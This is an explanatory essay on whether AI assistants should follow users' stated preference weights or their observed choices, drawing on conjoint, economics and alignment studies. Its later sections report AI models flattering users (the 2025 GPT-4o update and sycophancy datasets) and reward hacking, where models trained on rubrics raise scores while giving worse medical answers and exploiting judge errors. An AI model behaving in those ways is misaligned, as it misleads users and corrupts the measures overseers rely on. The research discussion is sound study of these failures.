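Better questions can make self-explication the more accurate method. Netzer and Srinivasan had people compare the importance of attributes two at a time, and chose each question based on the person's earlier answers. *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences*, an earlier version of the work (Srinivasan and Netzer, 2007), reports that for digital cameras this method correctly predicted people's top choice 35 to 52 per cent more often than the rival methods. If a rival got 40 people in 100 right, this method would get 54 to 61.

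In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), a conjoint study about fairness, participants judged how to allocate services and then rated the importance of each attribute. They too were generally good at identifying the attributes they had relied on, except for health issues.

Users' stated rankings were a worse guide to their choices for AI writing help. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the biggest influence on whether they wanted help, but it had almost no relation to their choices. The effort a message required had the strongest relation. The average ranks were close, 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so users hadn't dismissed effort. They mentioned urgency in 20 per cent of the reasons they gave immediately, but in 66 per cent of their accounts after the task.

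The market studies had some advantages over the AI experiments. A camera has a known list of attributes with definite levels, and the researchers asked about each one, but nobody has such a list for what makes an answer or a story good.

### Later choices as the yardstick

Nearly all these experiments score a method by how well it predicts what people later choose or rate highly. That is the right test of prediction, but it relies on the assumption that those choices and ratings reflect what people want, which supporters of stated weights dispute.

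Suppose the flat-hunter, who asked the assistant in a note not to let them fall for bright rooms again, picks the bright flat at eight of the next ten viewings. An assistant that always predicts the bright flat scores 80 per cent, while one that follows the note and always predicts the other flat scores 20 per cent, although it did what the user asked. Rewording the note would raise the second assistant's score only if the user wrote down the habit they wanted to break.

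Even in the lottery experiment, where nobody had to resist a sunny viewing, the advantage of choices over prompts grew with the number of reversals people made. Those reversals may reflect genuine preferences that the prompts missed, or they may be mistakes that the agent learned to repeat from the choices and that the prompts partly left out. The accuracy scores fit both readings. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for instance because people are impatient or want to look good.

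The preferences used to test these predictions are also inconsistent. In *PRISM-X*, people rated and ranked the same four models after the same conversations, and their ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite only 68.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o simulated each person using their demographics, stated wishes and values. After reading the real conversations, it picked the person's top-ranked model in 40.1 per cent of cases. That is a weak result, but 68.8 per cent is a fairer ceiling for it than 100.

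The answer depends even more on which behaviour counts as the choice. The model people wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favourite about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, not far above the 25 per cent expected by chance. A company that learned from which model people wrote to, instead of from their ratings, would often have optimized for the behaviour of a model that wasn't their favourite.

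Random variation in people's choices may not explain the whole gap between those choices and their stated priorities. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compared people's own rankings of what mattered with rankings inferred from their answers. The gap between the two rankings didn't differ significantly for people with stable answers and people with unstable ones.

Stated wishes can be steadier than choices. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of a good AI system from two years earlier, 92 per cent agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, even though the share using language models daily had risen from 5 to 32 per cent. It is easy to agree with one's own old text, and nearly half made edits when invited to. Still, a wish that people still endorse may deserve weight even if it predicts their next rating poorly.

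Marketers have sometimes compared forecasts with actual sales. Self-explication did well in four such tests, which shows that its accuracy extends beyond hypothetical choices. But sales are also choices, and they don't show whether buyers were glad of their purchases a year later.

### A prompt is not a set of weights

The AI experiments also tested a weaker form of stated preferences than decision analysts recommend. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read the 1,500 descriptions of a good AI system that PRISM participants wrote. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. Many attached conditions, asking for one kind of behaviour "by default" and another "if requested".

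A condition like that can be more useful than a number because it shows when a preference applies. But it doesn't show how much truthfulness the user would give up for a clearer or friendlier answer, so the system has to estimate that. Readers can also disagree about what such a text means. When two people independently coded which values a sample of the descriptions mentioned, their agreement was only moderate.

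The sliders in PRISM also didn't require participants to trade one criterion off against another. On average, participants rated helpfulness 90 out of 100 and factuality 89, before they had seen any of the answers they would compare. If all four answers to a question are about equally factual, factuality should have little effect on which one a person prefers, just as safety should have little effect on a choice among equally safe cars. A person could rate factuality 100 and prefer longer answers among four factual ones without either judgment being wrong.

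Swing weighting would ask users about the trade-offs, such as whether they would accept an answer twice as long to get sources for every claim. None of these AI experiments asked people anything like that, so they compared choices only with short prompts, surveys and profiles. How choices compare with carefully elicited weights remains untested in these experiments, though such weights were at least as good as choices in several of the market studies.

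## Which side people take when shown the conflict

Most experiments in the last section counted a stated priority as wrong if it failed to predict the person's later choices. Scoring choices by how well they fit the person's stated weights would create the opposite bias. Researchers can avoid both biases by showing people the result their weights imply and the result their choices imply, then asking which one they stand by.

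The test assumes that people judge better once they have seen the conflict. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, argue that reconsidered choices come closer to what someone would want after deliberating fully and without reasoning errors. They accept that this may not hold, because better but still imperfect conditions don't guarantee a better answer.

The person's verdict also means little unless the assistant presents both results fairly and lets them revise either. Suppose an assistant tells the flat-hunter, "Your bookings don't match your priorities. Would you like to fix them?" That wording implies that the bookings are the mistake. A fairer version would present two sets of weights in the same format, without saying where they came from. Set X would be the stated weights, which favour flat A, and set Y would be the captured weights, which favour flat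 B. The flat-hunter could pick one, change either, or leave the conflict alone. Structured decision making includes a similar step, but it doesn't hide where each result came from.

### A food charity's two models

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues described such a test in *WeBuildAI* (2019). They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food from shops and other donors. A dispatcher picks an organization, such as a shelter or food pantry, to receive each donation, and a volunteer drives the food there. On busy days a dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Twenty per cent of the recipient organizations got 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but somebody had to decide how much extra driving was acceptable to reach people in greater need.

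The researchers recruited 23 participants from among the charity's staff, its volunteers, and the organizations that give or receive food. Over a year, 15 of them finished all the individual sessions. Each built two models from the same factors, which included travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's area and weeks since the recipient's last donation.

1. **Choices.** Participants saw 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and chose which one should get the donation. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers, using a close relative of the Bradley–Terry formula.
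2. **Rules.** Participants gave points to different levels of each factor, tried their rules on a few pairs and adjusted them.
3. **Retraining.** Thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 comparisons, which updated the model learned from their choices.
4. **Comparison.** Participants answered 50 new comparisons. The researchers called the models X and Y, drew both as graphs on the same scale, and went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Participants then picked the model that better represented their thinking, and only afterwards learned which was which.

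Ten of the 15 took the model learned from their choices, and five took their own rules.

The learned model usually matched the 50 new answers better than the other model did. Of the 14 people with complete data, it was more accurate for ten, tied for one, and less accurate for three, all of whom were volunteers.

| | Learned from choices | Explicit rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 people | 83% | 78% |
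| R2, director of a shelter and food pantry | 90% | 76% |
| F3, member of the charity's staff | 92% | 86% |
| V5, volunteer | 56% | 80% |

R2 kept his rules even though the learned model matched far more of his answers. He thought a policy should come from principles, not case-by-case decisions, and he didn't trust his own answers to the comparisons. The model's 90 per cent agreement with those answers therefore gave him no reason to switch.

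F3 instead chose the model learned from her choices, because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. Her rules favoured poor areas, while her choices gave more weight to travel time because the comparisons reminded her of the charity's daily operations. She liked the rules as a way to push herself beyond that thinking. In choosing the learned model, she may have been endorsing its priorities or accepting the limits of her job.

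The other four people who kept their rules objected to something specific in the learned model. For example, the model might favour larger organizations when the participant thought size shouldn't matter. A graph of the weights let people see what they objected to, which an assistant that reported only accuracy would have hidden.

### What the ten-to-five split can show

Fifteen people are too few to show that people generally prefer models learned from choices. If all 15 had picked at random, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 30 per cent of the time.

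Timing also favoured the learned model. Many participants had built it last, so it reflected their current thinking. It also reflected some of their rules. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organizations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing the rules that size shouldn't matter, and then tried to apply that decision to the new comparisons. The learned model in the final test was therefore based partly on choices people had made after thinking about their principles.

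Even with the labels hidden, the comparison wasn't entirely neutral. Participants saw how each model's predictions compared with their 50 answers, and a model trained on similar answers tends to do well on that measure. The researchers could have balanced this by also asking participants to write down a few principles and showing them how well each model's predictions fit those principles.

Lee and colleagues noticed that the method affected what people thought about. Many participants found the comparisons emotional because they pictured real organizations, while one called scoring the factors "robotic". An assistant could influence the result in the same way. To present the conflict fairly, it would need to show the flat-hunter both photographs of the two flats and the two columns of weights, because they may side with their choices if they see only the photographs and with their principles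 if they see only the weights.

The charity's algorithm used one model from each of the 23 participants. For each donation, it combined the models' rankings of possible recipients by vote, with 46 per cent of the votes going to staff, 24 per cent to recipient organizations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. In a simulation with 1,760 past donations, the algorithm sent food to poorer areas than the dispatchers had, over slightly shorter distances. But the researchers didn't run the simulation separately with learned models and explicit rules, so the results don't show which kind works better.

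### Principles that people accept and then break

Economists have run larger experiments on a related conflict, between a person's choices and a general principle they accept. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested six axioms, or principles of rational choice. Under one of them, if you would pick flat A from A, B and C, you should also pick A when only A and B are available. The context effects described earlier violate this axiom.

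The 110 participants, mostly students, first decided for each axiom whether to have a choice made for them according to it or to choose for themselves. About 85 per cent accepted each axiom. They then chose between lotteries that the researchers had selected because people often break the axioms on them. People who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

Finally, participants saw each conflict on one screen, with the axiom beside the choices that broke it. They could drop the axiom, change their choices, do both or do nothing, and any of these decisions could determine their pay. The researchers also included axioms with the opposite recommendations, to find out how often people would accept a bad rule. Only about 10 per cent of participants accepted each one.

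| What people did about a conflict | Real axioms (468 conflicts) | Reversed axioms (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict with a real axiom, they changed their choices 79 per cent of the time. However, they changed their choices in slightly less than half of all conflicts.

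Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) narrowed the result further in *Reconsidering mistakes* by reanalysing the data with methods that allow for several answers coming from the same person. They found only two of the six axioms for which people changed their choices reliably more often than for the reversed version: the axiom about shorter lists, and transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. They then tested the axiom about shorter lists again in a new online experiment with 451 people. Participants who broke it after accepting it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the reversed version. The effect was real but much smaller than in the original laboratory data.

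### When people have a reason to break the rule

An experimenter can also make an axiom look more attractive than it is by leaving out the reasons for breaking it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They dropped the reversed axioms, whose presence may have made the real ones look sensible by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Participants could revise all their choices, including those that fitted the axiom.

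The researchers also displayed the lotteries so that people could see why they might break an axiom. In one pair, both lotteries had a 20 per cent chance of paying €30. The first had a 42 per cent chance of paying €9 and the second 38 per cent, so under the axiom people should choose the first. But there was also a 20 per cent chance that the first would pay nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who hates missing out might sensibly take the second.

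Under these conditions, acceptance of the axioms ranged from about 40 to 83 per cent. The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting and following the axiom, and intentional if they ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either description were intentional.

That seems to contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck, but much of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted. Herweg and colleagues included people who had never accepted the axiom. This makes sense if the question is whether people find the axioms convincing, but someone who rejects a rule and then breaks it has no conflict to resolve. Among people who had accepted the axiom at the start, the intentional share was about 30 percentage points lower for each axiom:

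| Axiom | Intentional share, everyone | Intentional share, people who first accepted the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lottery with better odds | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Treat lotteries with identical odds alike | 75% | 45% |
| Ignore a payment that both lotteries share | 91% | 63% |

People with a real conflict therefore took different sides depending on the principle. They mostly sided with the first, split about evenly on the next two, and leaned towards their choices on the last, although that lean could be due to chance. An assistant can't assume that users who accept a principle will always want it to override their choices.

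### Reconsidering investments for retirement

Benjamin and colleagues studied conflicts between people's own choices. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same investments in several ways. For example, one screen showed a gamble in two stages, and another showed the final odds. If a student chose differently on the two screens, the researchers showed both choices side by side, asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing or different things, and let the student change either choice.

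The researchers also showed students pairs of choices that were already consistent, to measure how often people would change an answer just because someone asked about it. The 237 students who came back for a second session revised inconsistent pairs 46 per cent of the time and consistent pairs only 1.9 per cent of the time. By the end of that session, two to four weeks after the first, their rate of inconsistency had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent.

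One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Students still chose differently when the screen also showed what could have happened but hadn't, such as an earlier investment turning out better. They may have considered that background relevant. If they had made their other choices consistent only to please the researchers, they would probably have made these consistent too.

Reconsidering made students' choices less noisy, but Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that it made students more or less cautious on average. Showing people their contradictions may therefore help an assistant even if it doesn't push them towards any particular answer. When a user's choices are more consistent, the assistant can estimate captured weights more precisely and more easily tell whether those weights really differ from the stated ones.

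### Could a test find the mistake without asking?

If an assistant could reliably tell which choices were mistakes, it could avoid asking the user. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of identifying mistakes in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals, but perfect reasoning, would choose differently.

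One method is to check whether the person misunderstood the options. Another is to treat low confidence as a warning sign. The third is to give people tasks that look like lotteries but involve no risk, so that each has a correct answer. If their errors in these tasks resemble a pattern in their lottery choices, the researcher concludes that the lottery pattern is a mistake too.

Bernheim and colleagues applied all three to two familiar patterns. One was people's reluctance to take small gambles. The other was the reversal described in the last section, in which people prefer a guaranteed prize but switch when both chances shrink in proportion. The methods gave conflicting answers:

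| Method | What it implies about the two patterns |
|---|---|
| Checking for misunderstanding | No evidence that they are mistakes |
| Low confidence | People who *don't* show them are making the mistake |
| Similar errors in riskless tasks | They are mistakes |

Each method has weaknesses. Checking for misunderstanding missed a substantial share of the wrong answers in the riskless tasks. People often reported low confidence because they were unsure a gamble would pay off or liked both options about equally, not because they thought they had chosen badly. The similarity between the risky and riskless tasks mostly disappeared when people understood that the riskless tasks involved no risk.

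So if the flat-hunter hesitates before booking flat B, the assistant shouldn't conclude that the booking is a mistake. The flat-hunter may like both flats, or may be wondering whether the landlord will accept them as a tenant. The assistant can ask about the hesitation, but shouldn't override the choice because of it.

### Decision aids for patients

This problem also arises in medical practice. Patient decision aids explain the treatments available for a condition, and some include a *values clarification* exercise, in which patients rate how much they care about things such as avoiding surgery or recovering quickly. Some aids then show which treatment best fits the ratings.

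A 2021 systematic review of trials by Holly Witteman and colleagues found that these exercises tend to bring patients' treatment choices closer to their stated values. That is encouraging if the ratings are right. But a trial that counts how often choices match stated values uses those values as its standard, much as the prediction experiments used choices.

Suppose a patient is leaning towards an operation because a relative recovered well from one, but rates avoiding surgery as most important, so the decision aid recommends tablets. If the patient takes the tablets, the trial records a match. It also records a match if the patient realizes that they care more about a lasting cure, changes the ratings and has the operation. But if the patient has the operation without changing the ratings, the trial records a mismatch, even though the patient may have a reason that the form didn't list.

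To test endorsement, researchers would have to record a patient's ratings and preferred treatment before showing the conflict, then record which one the patient changed. They could also ask months later whether the patient still agreed with the decision.

### Endorsement or deference?

People who change their answers may sincerely endorse the new ones, or may be deferring to whoever pointed out the problem. Benjamin and colleagues call this kind of pressure the central limitation of all such methods. Their consistent pairs show that students didn't change answers at random, but don't rule out deference, because a student who sees two answers that agree has no reason to think the researcher wants a change.

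Reversed axioms are a better check, because nobody has a good reason to follow them. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, some people accepted both an axiom and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit the real axiom in 40 per cent of conflicts and the reversed one in 19 per cent. If the 19 per cent is due to deference and confusion, about half of the 40 per cent could be too.

Deference and confusion may be more common online. In the new experiment by Bayle and colleagues, 78 per cent of people accepted the axiom about shorter lists, but 51 per cent also accepted its reverse. An assistant's users are probably more like these participants than like students in a supervised laboratory, and they may assume the assistant's calculations are right.

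Researchers can measure deference more directly by varying which side appears to have authority. Tosun and Navarro-Martinez did this in experiments on cooperation, reported in *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*. In their neutral version, participants could accept a selfish rule, which game theory recommends, or a cooperative one. The researchers then explained any conflict between the rules participants accepted and the decisions they made. A second version offered only the selfish rule, and a third didn't explain the conflicts. If more people switch to the selfish rule when it is the only one offered, some of them are probably following the experimenter's lead. Tosun and Navarro-Martinez conclude that most departures from the selfish rule were preferences, not mistakes.

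An AI developer could run a similar test on weights and choices. Half of the users would read that their choices don't fit their weights, and the other half that their weights don't fit their choices. Suppose 70 per cent side with their weights after the first message and 40 per cent after the second. If nobody reacts against the message, the results divide users into three groups:

- 40 per cent side with their weights whichever message they read.
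- 30 per cent side with their choices whichever message they read.
- 30 per cent side with whatever the message treats as correct.

The developer couldn't tell which group a particular user belonged to, but would know how much of the apparent endorsement came from the wording. The test should also vary whether people state their weights or make their choices first, which would remove the timing problem in the charity experiment. A follow-up a week later, with new flats and no mention of the earlier conflict, would show whether people still agreed with the side they had taken.

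Even sincere endorsement doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the lottery experiment described earlier, people often delegated to the less accurate agent. Someone might likewise endorse a set of weights because it looks tidy. Endorsement is better evidence of what the user has authorized than of what will make them happy.

### When people leave the conflict alone

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people left more than a third of their conflicts with real axioms unresolved. Some may have been tired, since the share left unresolved rose from 31 per cent at the first opportunity to 40 per cent at the last, though that difference could be due to chance. In another version, which produced more conflicts per person, the share rose from 33 to 65 per cent. An assistant that questions every mismatch will probably get careless answers, so it should ask only when the answer would change what it recommends.

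Others may have had nothing to fix. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument that a person can reasonably hold a general rule and still depart from it in a particular case. The flat-hunter might want commute to count for 0.6 overall and still want to see flat B because it overlooks a park they love. The assistant should then book a viewing of flat B as an exception and leave the weights unchanged. If the user makes the same exception four times in a row, the assistant can ask again.

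## What happens when each is optimized hard

The options so far have mostly been fixed, such as two flats, a pair of lotteries, or four answers to the same question. An optimizing AI system searches for the highest-scoring option it can find or, in training, learns to produce one. A measure of someone's preferences can work well on ordinary options and still fail on options selected for scoring well on it.

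Suppose the assistant judges a flat's light from its listing photographs. One listing in a hundred has a photograph so heavily edited that the flat gets a perfect score for light, which no other photograph achieves. A list of ten flats has about a 10 per cent chance of including an edited photograph, so the top score usually goes to a flat that really is bright. If the assistant searches 500 listings, the chance is over 99 per cent, and the top score almost certainly goes to a flat with an edited photograph. The measure is just as accurate for the average flat in both searches. The problem gets worse if letting agents notice which flats the assistant picks and start editing more photographs.

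A language model in training is like those agents, because it changes its responses in whatever direction raises the reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which the reward kept rising while the true quality of the responses got worse.

### How a reward model learns what sways raters

People who compare responses can't check everything in them. Suppose they pick the more confident of two otherwise similar responses 60 per cent of the time, and the longer of two otherwise similar responses 60 per cent of the time. If the only difference is that one response contains a subtle false claim, they pick the accurate one 65 per cent of the time, because many of them miss the error. The Bradley–Terry formula converts each percentage into a difference in reward, the logarithm of the odds:

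| Difference between the responses | How often raters pick the one that has it | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| More confident | 60% | 0.41 |
| Longer | 60% | 0.41 |
| Free of the false claim | 65% | 0.62 |

Accuracy has the largest effect of the three. But if the effects are additive, a long, confident response with the false claim gets 0.19 more than a short, hesitant one without it. The language model can easily make all its responses longer and more confident, but it may lack the knowledge to avoid false claims, so training tends to increase length and confidence first. The length effect is realistic, since length had the largest association with ratings of any feature measured in PRISM.

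A reward model with this fault can still do well on ordinary tests. Liu and colleagues report that the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B picked the better response in 95.1 per cent of pairs on RewardBench, a general test. It scored 44.8 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style. Four other reward models of the same type scored between 47 and 54 per cent on those pairs. Judge models that first read a short rubric, written with Liu and colleagues' method, scored 81 to 83 per cent. Explicit criteria have a real advantage here, but the responses did not come from models trained to satisfy the rubrics.

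### Agreement as a cue

Raters may also favour responses that agree with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with the user's views when it shouldn't. Some agreement is deserved, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

To test whether people tend to choose responses that agree with the user, the researchers had a language model grade responses from three public datasets on a scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. In earlier checks, the model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human labels about 92 per cent of the time.

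| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | More minus less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers acting as users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users of an open website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns valid claims, which deserve agreement. The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favor of agreement was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So people don't generally choose flattery, and how often they do depends on who they are and how researchers ask them.

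A weak preference can still cause problems in training. If most claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but their figures for the three datasets measure people's choices, not the behavior of a model trained on them.

Written criteria can encourage sycophancy too. The researchers selected 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge reward agreement. They trained a small language model on rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasized them. Randomly picked values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

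Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question caused a larger increase without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. An assistant that keeps a record of the flat-hunter's tastes might therefore agree too readily that an overpriced flat is a good idea.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

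OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this signal, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The episode therefore resulted partly from poor weighting of the signals and partly from user feedback.

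OpenAI's final checks relied heavily on the same kind of evidence as the new signal. Before the release, a small number of users tried the model, and their ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to back them up. It released the model based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

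The testers had also made a holistic judgment, and theirs was better. They were experienced model designers who spent a lot of time with each new model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. The problem was therefore relying on immediate approval, more than relying on holistic judgments. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

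OpenAI responded by adding an explicit criterion. It began building sycophancy tests into its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even if users' reactions look good.

### What Twitter users clicked on and what they wanted

Social media companies have optimized for people's behaviour on a much larger scale. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited the Twitter algorithm that ranked posts by engagement, such as likes and replies. For each user, they collected both the engagement-ranked feed and a feed that showed the newest posts first (*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, 2025).

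The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them. This fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues described earlier, in which a company that sees only behaviour can't tell what users value from what they find hard to resist.

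Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences. That reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

The audit compared two ways of learning from people's reactions to whole posts. Users rated posts, which is itself a holistic judgment, and nobody asked them how much criteria such as accuracy or politeness should count. The audit is good evidence against treating engagement as a preference, but it doesn't show whether a feed built on users' stated weights would have pleased them more.

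### A higher rubric score and a worse answer

Rubrics spell out what a response should do, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether that protects them from these problems. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with the usual weighted sum of criteria as the reward, then scored its responses in two ways. *Coverage* was the score on detailed criteria for each question, like those used in training. *Appropriateness* was the score on separate criteria written by physicians and kept out of training, such as whether the response clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

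Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long text.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the effects of the deletion and the needless test are no larger than noise. A model therefore gets a higher reward if it drops the main advice and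 mentions one more item.

The needless test didn't lower the score because no criterion ruled it out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that missing criteria cause problems even when the judge applying the rubric is fairly reliable. After training, judges using the rubric preferred the new model's responses, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model's. The new responses were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

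With a weak judge, the model also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and checked its decisions against three stronger models. At each checkpoint, they looked at the criteria the judge had newly credited since the last one. In medicine, the share of this credit that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent over training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Typical mistakes were giving full credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement or for only touching on the right topic. A model can therefore exploit a rubric much as it can exploit a human rater who misses a false claim.

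Rubrics help judges assess responses that nobody has optimized, though the same kind of list can be a poor target for training. Gunjal and colleagues asked language models to score medical answers that practitioners had approved and versions that the researchers had deliberately made worse. Models of every size were better at telling the two apart when they had the rubric, especially the smaller ones.

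### Criteria that overlap or outvote

Other failures come from adding up the criteria. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two responses to a question about the capital of France. One correctly says Paris, while the other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. If all the criteria count equally, the wrong answer can score higher.

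Higher weights for essential criteria help only up to a point. In the scheme Gunjal and colleagues used, four optional criteria together outweigh an essential one, by 1.2 to 1.0. Someone writing a long rubric can easily add that many without noticing the effect.

Overlapping criteria can also count the same merit several times. In another example from Yang and colleagues, one response explains both the benefits and drawbacks of longer opening hours, while a less informative one makes a recommendation. The second response wins because three of the criteria describe that recommendation in different words. People show a similar splitting bias when they weight attributes, but here the error is in the list of criteria and occurs even if every weight looks reasonable by itself.

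Rubrics written by language models often contain this kind of repetition. Liu and colleagues found that most examples in an existing dataset had at least seven criteria. When they deleted a few at random and retrained a reward model, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points. The deleted criteria evidently provided little information, but they would still have counted toward the score in a weighted sum.

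### Reward gain imbalance

Weights can also fail because of how a judge scores. Many judges give a graded score instead of a yes or no, and they are more decisive about some criteria than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, showed that the influence of a criterion on the reward is

influence of criterion k = wₖ × Δₖ

where wₖ is its weight and Δₖ is its *reward gain*, the average score of responses that meet the criterion minus the average score of responses that don't.

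Suppose a rubric gives accuracy a weight of 3 and clear headings a weight of 1. The judge spots headings easily but is hesitant about accuracy:

| | Weight | Average score if met | Average score if not met | Reward gain | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Clear headings | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An accurate response without headings typically gets 3 × 0.60 + 0.05 = 1.85 points, while an inaccurate response with headings gets 3 × 0.40 + 0.95 = 2.15. Accuracy would need a weight of 13.5 to have three times the influence of headings, because the two responses differ by only 0.20 on accuracy but by 0.90 on headings. As with the range of rents on a shortlist, the weight means little until someone knows how widely the scores vary.

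The obvious remedy, rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same reward gain, can make the rewards less accurate at ranking responses. Fan and colleagues tried it on PointRubric, a dataset built by Xie and colleagues with four responses to each question. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of questions for which the rewards put all four responses in the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent. The rescaling used the correct labels, so wrong labels didn't cause the drop. In the example above, raising the gain for accuracy from 0.2 to 1 would also make random errors in the accuracy scores five times as large.

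Unequal gains can also help, because they widen the better response's lead when it meets the criteria with high gains. Mistral-7B ordered 99 per cent of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, compared with 86 per cent when it favoured the worse one.

Fan and colleagues then compared equal weights with the dataset's official weights, which are 3 for mandatory "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. They made ten comparisons, using two judges and five ways of processing the scores. The official weights did worse in four, the same in two and better in four. The differences were small. Where the official weights did worse, they led to two to five fewer correct answers out of 521 questions.

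Even so, it is surprising that they lost at all, because the correct ranking ordered the responses by their totals under the official weights. A perfect judge using those weights would have ranked every response correctly. The experiment tested whether the judge's scores, combined using the weights, could reproduce that ranking, not whether the weights reflected what anyone wanted. GPT-4o produced the labels behind the totals. Xie and colleagues checked 100 responses by hand and agreed with those labels on about 91 per cent of criteria, counting each criterion by its weight.

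Limiting extreme scores worked better than making the gains equal. Fan and colleagues clipped unusually high and low scores so that no single criterion could move the total too far. When they used the clipped scores as the reward for Mistral-7B, its WritingBench result rose from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 for the raw scores. A separate critic model graded the responses on a scale from 10 to 100.

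### Other ways to combine the criteria

If the weighted sum is part of the problem, a developer can keep the criteria and combine them differently. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared several methods on the same medical criteria:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
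| Weighted sum with shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Credit only for meeting a whole group of criteria | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a judge given the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

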